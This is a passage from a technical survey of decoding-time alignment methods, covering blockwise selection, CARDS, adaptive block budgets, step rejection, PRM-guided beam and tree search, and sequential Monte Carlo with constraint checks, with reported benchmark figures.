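Scoring after every token takes many reward calls, and the prefix being scored often stops in the middle of a phrase. A decoder can instead have the base model generate a longer piece, such as 32 tokens or a sentence, before calling the reward model. If the score is low, the decoder discards the piece and generates another from the same prefix. These methods differ mainly in where a piece ends and how the decoder decides whether to keep it.

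### Best-of-K, block by block

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network to estimate the prefix value and use it to choose between blocks. The simpler of their two training methods, CD-FUDGE, adapts earlier work by Yang and Klein. The base model writes a complete reply, a reward model scores it, and the network learns to predict that final reward from every prefix of the reply. The loss for one reply is

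$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat V(x_{1:t}) - r(x_{1:T})\big)^2.$$

A single rollout gives a noisy label, because the same opening can lead to both good and bad replies. But the prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean label, so with enough rollouts the score approaches the prefix value.

The other method, CD-Q, trains a prefix's score towards the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Training uses the actual reward only at the end marker. FaRMA works the same way but uses the maximum instead of the average. CD-Q can learn from replies the base model did not write, but it still needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

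At decoding time, the base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens from the current prefix. The decoder keeps the one with the highest score,

$$x_t = \underset{x_t^{(1)},\dots,x_t^{(K)}}{\arg\max}\ \hat V\big(x_{1:t-1}, x_t^{(k)}\big),$$

and repeats this until it picks a block that ends the reply. For the same K, this generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but a user can start reading after M tokens instead of waiting for K whole replies.

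Mudgal and colleagues also used blockwise selection to match the reward of best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller. An upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model may explain this. The bound is log K − (K−1)/K for best-of-K, and blockwise selection multiplies it by the number of blocks. With K = 4 and four blocks, the bound is about 2.5, which best-of-K reaches only at K = 34.

Picking the highest-scoring block does not sample from the tilted target, and the choice depends only on the order of the scores. In the A/B example with K = 4 and an exact check on the final unit, blockwise selection with exact prefix values is correct 72% of the time, compared with 68% for sequential Monte Carlo with four particles and 59% for best-of-four. With the scorer that ranks A higher, blockwise selection falls to 34% and sequential Monte Carlo to 49%. Resampling sometimes keeps a B particle despite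 its low score, whereas blockwise selection keeps B only if all four candidates are B.

### Accept or redraw

A prefix scorer needs new training for every new reward. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this with CARDS, a method that calls an ordinary outcome reward model at chosen points in the text. They expect such a model to score a prefix accurately if the prefix ends with a complete phrase or thought.

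1. The base model writes one token at a time, and before each token the decoder computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Entropy tends to be low within a phrase and high where a new one begins.
2. When the entropy reaches a threshold, the segment ends with the token before. The decoder also cuts off segments that exceed a limit, such as 32 tokens.
3. The reward model scores the prompt, the text accepted so far and the new segment together.
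4. The decoder accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \exp\frac{r(x_{1:t}) - \tau_t}{\beta}\right).$$

After a rejection, it returns to the previous prefix and draws a new segment.

The reward threshold $\tau_t$ rises linearly over the reply because longer prefixes tend to score higher. It starts halfway between the bare prompt's score and the final goal. With β = 0.7, the main setting, a segment that scores at or above the threshold always passes. A segment one point below passes 24% of the time, and one two points below passes 6%.

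Exact rejection sampling would set $\tau_t$ to the highest possible reward. CARDS sets it lower to save time, so it treats all segments above the threshold alike. The accepted text therefore does not follow the tilted target exactly, and errors can compound from one segment to the next.

CARDS took 76 minutes to generate 100 replies of 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, while best-of-20 and ARGS each took almost four hours. Per reply, CARDS needed 833 passes of the base model and 39 reward calls. Best-of-20 needed 2,560 passes and 20 reward calls, and ARGS needed 128 passes and 5,120 reward calls.

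The evidence on quality is less clear. GPT-4 rated the LLaMA replies 6.28 out of 10 with CARDS, 5.80 with best-of-20 and 5.82 with ARGS. With Mistral 7B as the base model, CARDS raised the guiding reward model's score from 5.05 to 12.49, but GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.05 to 7.65 and a second reward model's score only from 6.05 to 6.14. Li and colleagues note that reward models encode somewhat different preferences, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the extra reward is specific to the guiding reward model.

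Entropy may not find better places to stop than punctuation does. In a test on Mistral, ending every segment at a full stop earned a slightly higher GPT-4 rating than the entropy rule, 7.80 against 7.66. The entropy rule's advantage was speed, as it used 568 base-model passes instead of 880. Segments of varying length are also awkward to generate in parallel. When the program handled four replies at once and ended their segments together, the average reward dropped from 12.17 to 9.74.

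### A larger budget for the opening

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) again uses fixed blocks and keeps the top-scoring candidate, but varies the number of candidates from block to block. The method, AdaSearch, is based on the idea that the first tokens largely determine how a reply turns out. For example, a reply that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give harmful instructions.

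For a 128-token reply in four blocks of 32, the main schedule draws 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8. A uniform schedule draws 30 for each block, and a growth schedule draws 8, 16, 32 and then 64. All three generate 3,840 tokens, the same number as best-of-30. GPT-4.1 compared the results with unsteered text on 300 prompts per data set, and the table gives the win rates averaged over eight base models. HarmfulQA contains harmful questions, the IMDb task is to continue a film review in a positive tone, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

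| Win rate against unsteered text | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA | IMDb | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 70% | 79% | 81% | 55% |
| Blocks, growing budget | 72% | 82% | 80% | 57% |
| Blocks, uniform budget | 75% | 86% | 85% | 63% |
| Blocks, shrinking budget | 78% | 88% | 87% | 68% |

On every data set, switching from whole replies to uniform blocks helped more than shifting the budget toward earlier blocks. With 300 prompts, the win rate for a single base model has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so individual comparisons are uncertain, but their direction is fairly consistent. On HH-RLHF, the shrinking budget beat the uniform one for seven of the eight models and tied with it for the other.

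When two GSM8K answers were both correct, GPT-4.1 had instructions to favour the clearer and more detailed one, with a strong preference for length, so the GSM8K column does not measure accuracy.

To explain the result, Quamar and colleagues measured how much the reward varied between candidates for the same block, on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. The variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. Extra candidates are more useful where candidates differ more, which favours sampling more of them at the start. However, a reward model may also score very short texts erratically, which would add noise to the variance. Separating real differences from noise requires knowing how well the early scores predict the final ones.

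### Partial scores compared with final scores

A reward model trained only on finished replies could, in theory, give a prefix any score. Three of these groups measured how trained models behave. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, the third group, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), took pairs of replies with a known human preference, cut both after the same number of tokens, and checked whether the preferred reply still scored higher.

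| | Comparison | Data | Early in the reply | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quamar and colleagues | Partial and final score of a reply | 50 HH-RLHF prompts, one reward model | Pearson 0.51, Kendall 0.42 after 32 tokens | Pearson 0.97, Kendall 0.84 after 96 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Partial and final score of a reply | HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, one reward model each | Weaker correlation | Stronger correlation |
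| Xie and colleagues | Order of two cut replies and the preference between the full ones | HH-RLHF pairs | 57% agreement after 5 tokens | 60% agreement after 50 tokens |

Ignoring ties, a Kendall's coefficient of 0.42 means that the partial scores put two replies in the same order as the final scores 71% of the time, and 0.84 means 92%. Quamar and colleagues call their scorer a process reward model, but for these prompts it is a general preference model, so the result is relevant to ordinary reward models.

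Li and colleagues tested whether the reward model can pick the better of two replies from partial text. Its accuracy came closest to that on full replies when the text was split into entropy-based segments. The alternatives were a language model that evaluates its own text and a score derived from a fine-tuned model's token probabilities. These change the scoring rule as well as the segments, so the test does not isolate the effect of where segments end.

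Xie and colleagues report lower agreement rates partly because they measure agreement with people's judgments, a harder standard than the reward model's own later score. Some of the shortfall also arises because the first few tokens of a reply often contain too little information to judge it. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, saw only five tokens, they preferred the opening of the better reply in fewer than 45% of pairs.

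### Training the scores to agree

Xie and colleagues propose two goals for a reward model that scores prefixes. Score consistency requires that if one reply scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Preference consistency requires that prefix scores match what people would prefer on reading the prefixes. They prove that with a score-consistent model, greedy search finds the highest-scoring reply, whether the search proceeds by tokens or by blocks.

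No useful scorer can achieve full score consistency. In the earlier example, opening P leads to a reply worth 6 or one worth −6, and opening Q leads to a reply worth 4. Full consistency requires P to score at least as high as Q, because 6 beats 4, and Q to score at least as high as P, because 4 beats −6. Only a tie meets both conditions, and a tie gives a greedy search no reason to choose P. So the 100% agreement that Xie and colleagues describe as ideal is the wrong target whenever an opening can lead to both good and bad replies.

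Their training method, SP-PRM, starts with randomly cut pairs of replies, as PARGS does. A fifth of the HH-RLHF training set yields 291,371 of them. SP-PRM then scores every cut pair with a larger reward model and drops the pair if the losing reply's prefix scores higher. It weights the remaining pairs in proportion to $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the larger model's implied preference. A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.5, a gap of 2 gives 2.7 and a gap of 5 gives 25, so training concentrates on pairs whose prefixes already differ clearly in score.

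After training, agreement with the known preferences was above 55% at five tokens and about 65% at fifty. The improvement was modest at fifty tokens and hardly detectable at five, but steering still improved. The next table shows how often GPT-4 rated the steered reply at least as good as an unsteered one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| | Ordinary reward model | Cut pairs, no filter | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
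| ARGS | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| CARDS | 66% | 64% | 67% |
| Beam search over 30-token blocks | 66% | 62% | 70% |
| Best-of-64 | 70% | 66% | 75% |

Without the filter, every method did worse with a reward model trained on cut pairs than with the ordinary reward model. Labels inherited from the full reply are evidently noisy enough to do harm here, although the same kind of training helped PARGS on summaries.

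Best-of-64, in the last row, never scores an unfinished reply, yet it gained at least as much as the methods that do. On GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter base model, best-of-8 gained more than any other method, rising from 50.5% to 61.0%. Much of SP-PRM's benefit may therefore come from a reward model that is better at judging whole answers, since it has had extra training and guidance from a larger model.

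### The opening is the hardest part to score

The rising correlations show that a reward model's partial scores are not arbitrary, but the later figures are weaker evidence that these scores can guide search well than they appear. After 96 of 128 tokens, three quarters of the final text is already in place, and a reward model tends to give similar texts similar scores. Both scores also come from the same reward model, so the correlation can be high even if the model scores flattery too highly at every length.

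Differences between prompts can raise the correlation too. A reward model might give low scores to every reply to a hostile prompt and high scores to every reply to a friendly one. Across 50 prompts, its partial scores would then predict its final scores well, even if it could not rank two openings for the same prompt, which is the only ranking a decoder needs.

AdaSearch draws more than half of its candidates for the first block, where the correlation is 0.51, and it never returns to an opening it has discarded. By the third block, the correlation is 0.97, but the candidates differ much less, so there is less to gain from choosing well.

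A correlation of 0.51 is still useful. If it holds between openings for a single prompt and the scores are normally distributed, the best-scoring of 64 openings would lead to a final score 1.2 standard deviations above average, about half the gain from a perfect scorer. With 30 openings, the gain would be 1.0. Raising the correlation from 0.51 to 0.6 would help slightly more than doubling the number of openings.

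The win rates support this reading. GPT-4.1, which took no part in the steering, preferred outputs from the shrinking budget to those from the growing one on all four data sets, so early scores must carry some information. Whether they are accurate enough for choosing blocks depends on the task. In the A/B example, a scorer that gets the opening wrong makes blockwise selection much worse than writing four complete drafts. A better test would take several openings for the same prompt, sample many continuations from each, and compare each opening's early score with the average final reward of its continuations.

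### Rejecting a reasoning step

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) present a method that builds on measurements of this kind. They work on competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward and estimate the prefix value, which they call recoverability, from sampled continuations.

One test sampled 27 candidate steps from the same prefix and ran 16 continuations from each. The median success rate was 94%, and only two candidates had a rate of 50% or below. With so few bad candidates, a decoder can accept most steps on the first attempt and use extra computation only to replace the rare bad one. Drawing 64 candidates to find the best would mostly waste computation.

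The method, self-step rejection, adds a small set of trainable weights to the base model to form an acceptance gate. These weights are switched off while the base model writes and switched on when the gate scores a step. The gate reads the problem, the accepted prefix and the new step, and compares the model's scores for "+" and "−" as the next token. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are those scores, the rule is to accept the step when

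$$\sigma(\ell^+ - \ell^-) \ge \eta.$$

Otherwise the decoder draws a new step from the same prefix. If eight attempts at a position all fail, it keeps the one with the highest score. Once it has rejected 12 steps across the whole answer, it accepts every step after that. A step here can be up to 2,048 tokens, much longer than a block in AdaSearch.

Labeling training steps by measuring how much each one changes the success rate requires many continuations. A typical change is about five percentage points, and detecting it reliably takes roughly 1,600 continuations before the step and as many after it. With 16 continuations at each point, only 2% to 24% of the changes were distinguishable from noise, depending on the model.

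Xiong and colleagues therefore compare the model's success rate from each prefix with its success rate from the start of the answer. They set a barrier 30% below the starting rate, so a problem the model solves 89% of the time has a barrier of 62%. Steps after which the success rate stays clearly above the barrier count as good, and the first step after which it falls clearly below counts as bad. Later steps get no label, because their low success rate may be inherited from the earlier mistake. Training also includes pairs of good and bad steps from the same prefix, so that the gate cannot do well just by recognising hard problems. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

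The experiments tested three base models on 293 problems from five contest sets, with results averaged over three runs. The table shows accuracy, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single pass in brackets.

| | Single pass | Self-step rejection | Majority vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% (1.21×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
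| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

For two of the three models, the gate did about as well as a majority vote or slightly better, using less than a fifth of the tokens. The averages give each contest set equal weight, and three of the sets have only 30 to 33 problems, so small differences mean little. The gate's gain over a single pass is larger and appears in every set for every model.

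Redrawing steps at random left Qwen3-14B at 54.5% accuracy, so the improvement depends on which steps the gate rejects. Dropping the same-prefix pairs from training cut accuracy to 58.5%, which supports the distinction between ranking candidates for one prefix and telling easy problems from hard ones. Labelling every later step below the barrier as bad cut accuracy to 57.1%. The gate also needs fairly long steps. With a 512-token limit, accuracy was 54.4%, no better than a single pass.

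## Beam search and tree search guided by process reward models

Blockwise selection carries a single text forward, so one bad choice can spoil the whole answer. Beam search keeps several prefixes at once, as sequential Monte Carlo does, but selects them by rank instead of at random. It extends the highest-scoring prefixes and permanently discards the rest. This treats the scores as correct, and no later weight compensates for a prefix that the scorer overrated.

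### Beam search over reasoning steps

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version of beam search with a budget of N candidates per round and M extensions for each surviving prefix.

1. The base model writes N candidate first steps.
2. A PRM scores each one.
3. The decoder keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores.
4. The base model writes M different next steps for each survivor, which makes N candidates again, and the decoder returns to the second operation.

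With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four prefixes each round. It stops when the answers are complete or after 40 rounds. The decoder then adds up the scores of all finished solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

M controls how severely the search prunes. With M = 1 it drops nothing and becomes best-of-N. With M = N it keeps one prefix, which is blockwise selection. (The term "beam width" can mean either the number of prefixes kept or, as in Snell and colleagues' paper, the number of extensions.)

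The prefixes that beam search keeps may all descend from the same first step. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) limits this by splitting the budget among several independent beam searches and combining their answers at the end.

The next table shows these methods applied to the A/B example, with four candidates per unit and an exact check on finished answers. Beam search keeps two prefixes and extends each twice. DVTS runs two trees, each keeping one prefix.

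| Chance of a correct answer | Exact prefix values | Scorer that prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 59% | 59% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 68% | 49% |
| DVTS | 67% | 39% |
| Beam search | 67% | 36% |
| Blockwise selection | 72% | 34% |

Keeping a second prefix barely helps against the wrong scorer. It overrates every A, so both places go to A in 97% of runs.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search cannot return to a prefix it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree of prefixes and chooses which part to extend in each round. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a version with four operations.

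1. Selection. Starting from the prompt, the algorithm moves down the tree, favouring prefixes with high average scores but also trying ones it has rarely visited.
2. Expansion. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the base model writes several possible next steps.
3. Evaluation. The base model continues from a new prefix to a finished answer, and the PRM scores that answer.
4. Update. The algorithm includes this score in the average of every prefix on the path back to the prompt, and adds one to their visit counts.

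A common selection rule picks the child with the largest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n_{\text{child}}}},$$

where $Q$ is the child's average score, the $n$ are visit counts and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the parent has had ten visits. A child with eight visits and an average of 0.2 gets 0.47, while a child with two visits and an average of 0.1 gets 0.64. The next visit goes to the second child, whose low average may only be bad luck.

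Repeated visits can correct an early misjudgement, but each one requires a full continuation. Snell and colleagues tested a simpler variant, lookahead search, which drops the random exploration. It works like beam search, except that the base model continues each candidate for up to k more steps, always choosing the most probable token, and the PRM scores the result. They count this as k + 1 times the computation of ordinary beam search.

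### Easy and hard problems in 2024

Snell and colleagues ran these methods on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and budgets of up to 256 answers. They first tried a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, but even best-of-N could exploit its errors. They suspected that the labeled solutions, which GPT-4 wrote, differed too much from PaLM 2's. They instead trained a PRM on rollouts from their own base model, so its scores estimate the prefix value.

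Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same total compute.

The results also depended on difficulty, measured by the base model's success rate over 2,048 attempts at each problem. On the easiest two fifths of problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two fifths, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

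The base model often solves easy problems without search, so a stronger search can improve little and may mainly select solutions with features that the PRM wrongly rewards. Some of the solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps.

Choosing the search method by problem difficulty came close to the accuracy of best-of-64 with 16 samples. However, this count excludes the samples used to estimate difficulty, which were eight times as many as the largest search used.

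### Larger budgets and other benchmarks

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, February 2025) compares beam search with independent sampling on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer is correct. The beam search used either a PRM or a value model trained only on final outcomes. The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

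| Search minus independent sampling | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | PRM, 1 answer | PRM, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison favors beam search because it counts only finished answers. Beam search generated eight candidate steps for every prefix it kept, so it used roughly eight times as much generation, both when it led early on and when it later fell behind.

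Search did worst here on hard problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found it most useful on fairly hard ones. The two studies used different measures. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one, so it favours varied attempts. Snell and colleagues required both methods to choose one answer using the same imperfect PRM. Coverage is the better measure when a program can check every answer, as in formal theorem proving.

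Yu and colleagues also examined where failed searches went wrong. With 64 candidates and eight survivors, 77% to 89% of failures included a round in which the value model discarded every prefix that could still lead to a correct answer. Choosing survivors at random, with better odds for higher-scoring prefixes, made this less common. A moderate level of randomness raised the share of successful selections by 2 to 12 percentage points across four test settings. This makes beam search more like the resampling in sequential Monte Carlo, but without the corrective weights.

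Cinquin and colleagues used a stronger pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM, on 23 mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are from October 2025.

| | Accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-eight |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-eight | 72.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% | 1 |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
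| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree. It often jumped between unfinished solutions until the budget ran out, and reached a finished answer only 53% of the time.

An odd result on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% there while best-of-eight scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, the averages are 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-eight. Tree search may therefore be slightly more accurate than its average in the table, but a 0.4-point gain would not justify using eleven times the tokens.

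At least one of the eight independent answers was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the PRM missed many correct solutions even when it scored them in full. Its scores correlated less with final correctness earlier in a solution (0.37 ten steps before the end, compared with about 0.5 near the end). Monte Carlo tree search uses only the scores of finished answers, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

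### Selecting for the scorer's errors

A candidate's score combines its quality with the scorer's error, so picking the highest of many scores favours candidates with large positive errors as well as good ones. If several next steps are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score is on average 0.10 too high among four candidates, 0.18 among 16 and 0.23 among 64.

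This inflation does not necessarily reduce accuracy. If errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad steps, a higher score still means a step is more likely to be good. Bad steps that score above the good ones can reduce accuracy. Suppose 30% of the base model's candidate steps are good and score 0.8, and 68% are bad and score 0.4. The other 2% are bad but score 0.95, perhaps because they restate an earlier line in confident wording.

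| Candidates compared | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is good | 30% | 71% | 81% | 72% | 27% |
| Winner is an overrated bad step | 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

Considering more candidates at first helps the decoder avoid bad steps, but beyond about eight, the extra candidates mostly help it find steps that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the search keeps raising the score after the score has stopped tracking quality.

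Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates are worth comparing. If $\Delta$ is the quality gap between a good and a bad candidate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors, their limit is

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is between two and three candidates when the gap equals the standard deviation, and about 16 when the gap is 2.33 standard deviations. But the formula assumes exactly one good candidate, no matter how many the base model writes. If the share of good candidates stays constant and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, comparing more candidates always helps. A decline in practice therefore suggests systematic errors, such as the overrated steps described above.

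Their experiments, from March 2026, do support the broader point that a better scorer makes wider search worthwhile. They compared a single sample per step with a beam search that keeps four prefixes and extends each four times, using 5,975 questions in ten subjects from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark.

| Accuracy, single sample → beam search | Scored by a PRM | Scored by the base model's own confidence |
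|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% → 51.2% | 42.4% → 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% → 65.4% | 59.7% → 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 75.1% | 71.3% → 71.4% |

The standard errors for beam search run from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so the two declines could be due to chance. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (December 2025) saw a similar pattern in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, which tested eight open models of up to 235 billion parameters. They ranked prefixes by the model's own probabilities and found that wider beams left accuracy flat or lowered it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

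Repeated selection increases the risk that a search will discard every prefix that could still lead to a correct answer, a possibility Joo and Klabjan (2026) consider in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. If the chance of this is 5% at each step, only 36% of searches still have such a prefix after 20 steps. A wider beam lowers the chance, because several bad prefixes must then outscore all the good ones at the same step. The calculation applies best to models that cannot correct their mistakes, since models that can are able to reach a correct answer from more prefixes.

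Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, assumes that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors. It chooses the set $S$ of survivors that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} \hat V_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, and $B$ reflects the likely size of the errors. For two identical prefixes the square root is 2, and for two completely different ones it is 1.41. If $B$ is 0.5, a duplicate must therefore score 0.29 higher than a different prefix to take its place.

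The A/B example shows why variety can be worth a lower score. If beam search always keeps one A and one B when both are available, it is correct 65% of the time with either scorer. Its accuracy falls by two points when the scores are exact but rises by 29 points when they are wrong. In August 2026, Joo and Klabjan reported that maximin search improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

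### When dropping weak branches is right

A user who needs only one correct answer has no reason to preserve A's share of the tilted target. With exact values, following B whenever it appears is the best use of the budget, so blockwise selection beats sequential Monte Carlo in this case. Pruning is also safe when a step is certain to be wrong, for example when a proof checker finds it invalid.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, argue that search relies too heavily on scores from a PRM, and their particle filter beat DVTS on two mathematics benchmarks. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that ranks prefixes by token probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and uses the reward model only on finished answers rather than at every step. It finds that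 beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-N in this setting.

### Value-guided search over long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, often with false starts and corrections, so it is hard to tell where one step ends. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores blocks of 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't need to identify steps.

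The value model's training data came from four DeepSeek models of different sizes, which wrote solutions to about 45,000 problems. Each solution was cut at four random points, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a new ending from each cut. The value model learned to predict, after every token of the ending, whether the result would be correct, wrong or unfinished. Its probability for "correct" estimates the prefix value for the smallest model.

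The search gives each surviving prefix two extensions, and uses several DVTS trees at larger budgets. It ends with a majority vote that weights each answer by its value. The table shows average accuracy in May 2025 on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American contests.

| Base model and number of answers | Plain majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
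| DeepSeek 7B, 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

Much of the gain came from scoring finished answers. With the 1.5B model, a value-weighted vote over independent answers reached 43.2%, and search added only 2.5 points. Still, choosing blocks by value worked better than choosing them at random, so the intermediate scores were useful. With two older PRMs, the same search reached 40.2% and 41.6%, little better than a plain vote, probably because those models had not been trained on such long reasoning.

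The answers averaged 11,219 tokens, or fewer than three blocks, so the search made only a few selections per answer. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, which is consistent with over-optimisation because smaller blocks mean more selections, each based on less new text.

Search's advantage over voting nearly disappeared with the 14B model, and on AIME 2025 it scored 59.6% while voting scored 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the endings in the value model's training data, which the 1.5B model generated. They expect stronger models to need new value models.

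Leading models now do much of their exploring and correcting within one long answer, so an outside search adds less. Recent work on step-by-step search concentrates on small models, where it can greatly reduce computation. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (September 2026) reported that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. Beam search has also become a way to test new PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) uses it with Qwen3-1.7B, keeping four prefixes and extending each up to 12 times. At the widest setting, its PRM beat a value model trained only on outcomes by 4.9% on both MATH500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam questions.

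## Hand-written checks and learned future values

Most of the methods described so far take their scores from a reward model. In some tasks, a short program can check whether an unfinished text still obeys the rules, and sequential Monte Carlo can use the result to weight its particles. Researchers had applied the algorithm to traditional language-processing tasks since at least 2011. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used it to impose constraints on large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023).

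### Constraints as small programs

In their system, the user writes the task as a small program, and every particle runs its own copy. The program can draw the next token from the base model, or insert a required token and multiply the particle's weight by the probability the base model gives that token. It can also test a condition and set the weight to zero if the text doesn't meet it.

These operations cover more than grammar. To fill a gap before a fixed ending, the program draws tokens for the gap and then inserts the ending, so particles gain weight if their text makes the ending likely. The program can also write a single text that suits two prompts, by drawing each word using the first prompt and weighting it by its probability under the second. If one prompt asks for a fruit and the other for a colour, "apple" might have probability 0.4 under the first and 0.0001 under the second,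 while "orange" has 0.1 and 0.05. The product of the two probabilities is then 125 times higher for "orange".

A simpler way to enforce a rule is token masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. Masking can lead the text into a dead end. Suppose no word may have more than five letters, and one text begins "The firm's vice". The most likely next word under the base model is "president", which is too long, and the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.02. Masking scales that total up to 1, and the text continues with something odd. After "The firm's boss", the allowed tokens might have a total probability of 0.7. Sequential Monte Carlo uses these totals as weights, so the second text is 35 times as likely to be copied. PARGS, the token-level decoder described earlier, discards a sum of the same kind.

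Lew and colleagues also changed the resampling. They extend each particle in several ways and draw the survivors without replacement, which avoids using computation on identical copies.

### Cheap checks and costly checks

Masking requires a check on every possible next token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. A grammar parser is fast enough for this, but running a program or a simulation is not. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore divide the work. A cheap check $c$ masks the next-token probabilities, and a costly check $d$ scores only the token that each particle actually draws. When $c$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the weight for one step is

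$$w_t = \Big(\sum_{v} p(v\mid x_{1:t-1})\,c(x_{1:t-1},v)\Big)\cdot\frac{d(x_{1:t})}{d(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The sum is the total probability of the allowed tokens, which corrects for the masking. The fraction applies the ratio rule to the compute-intensive check.

Even a parser takes noticeable time to check the whole vocabulary. To save time, the program spells out one random string a character at a time, following the grammar, and collects every token it completes along the way. It then chooses one of those tokens. Dividing each token's weight by its chance of being in the collection keeps the weights correct on average.

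Loula and colleagues tested the system on four tasks.

| Task | Cheap check | Costly check | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a planning goal in a formal language | Grammar | Simulate a known plan and compare the outcome with the goal so far | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Write Python for data science | None | Run the finished statements on a test case and look for errors | Llama 3 70B |
| Write a database query in SQL | Grammar | Check that each column belongs to the table the query uses | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct |
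| Write a drug-like molecule as text | Grammar | Check that the partial molecule is chemically valid | Llama 3.1 8B |

The Python particles advance by a full line instead of a token between weightings, so that the algorithm compares programs at similar points. Two of the compute-heavy checks use information that a user may not have. The goal check needs a plan that reaches the goal, and the Python check runs on the benchmark's own test case.

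### What resampling added

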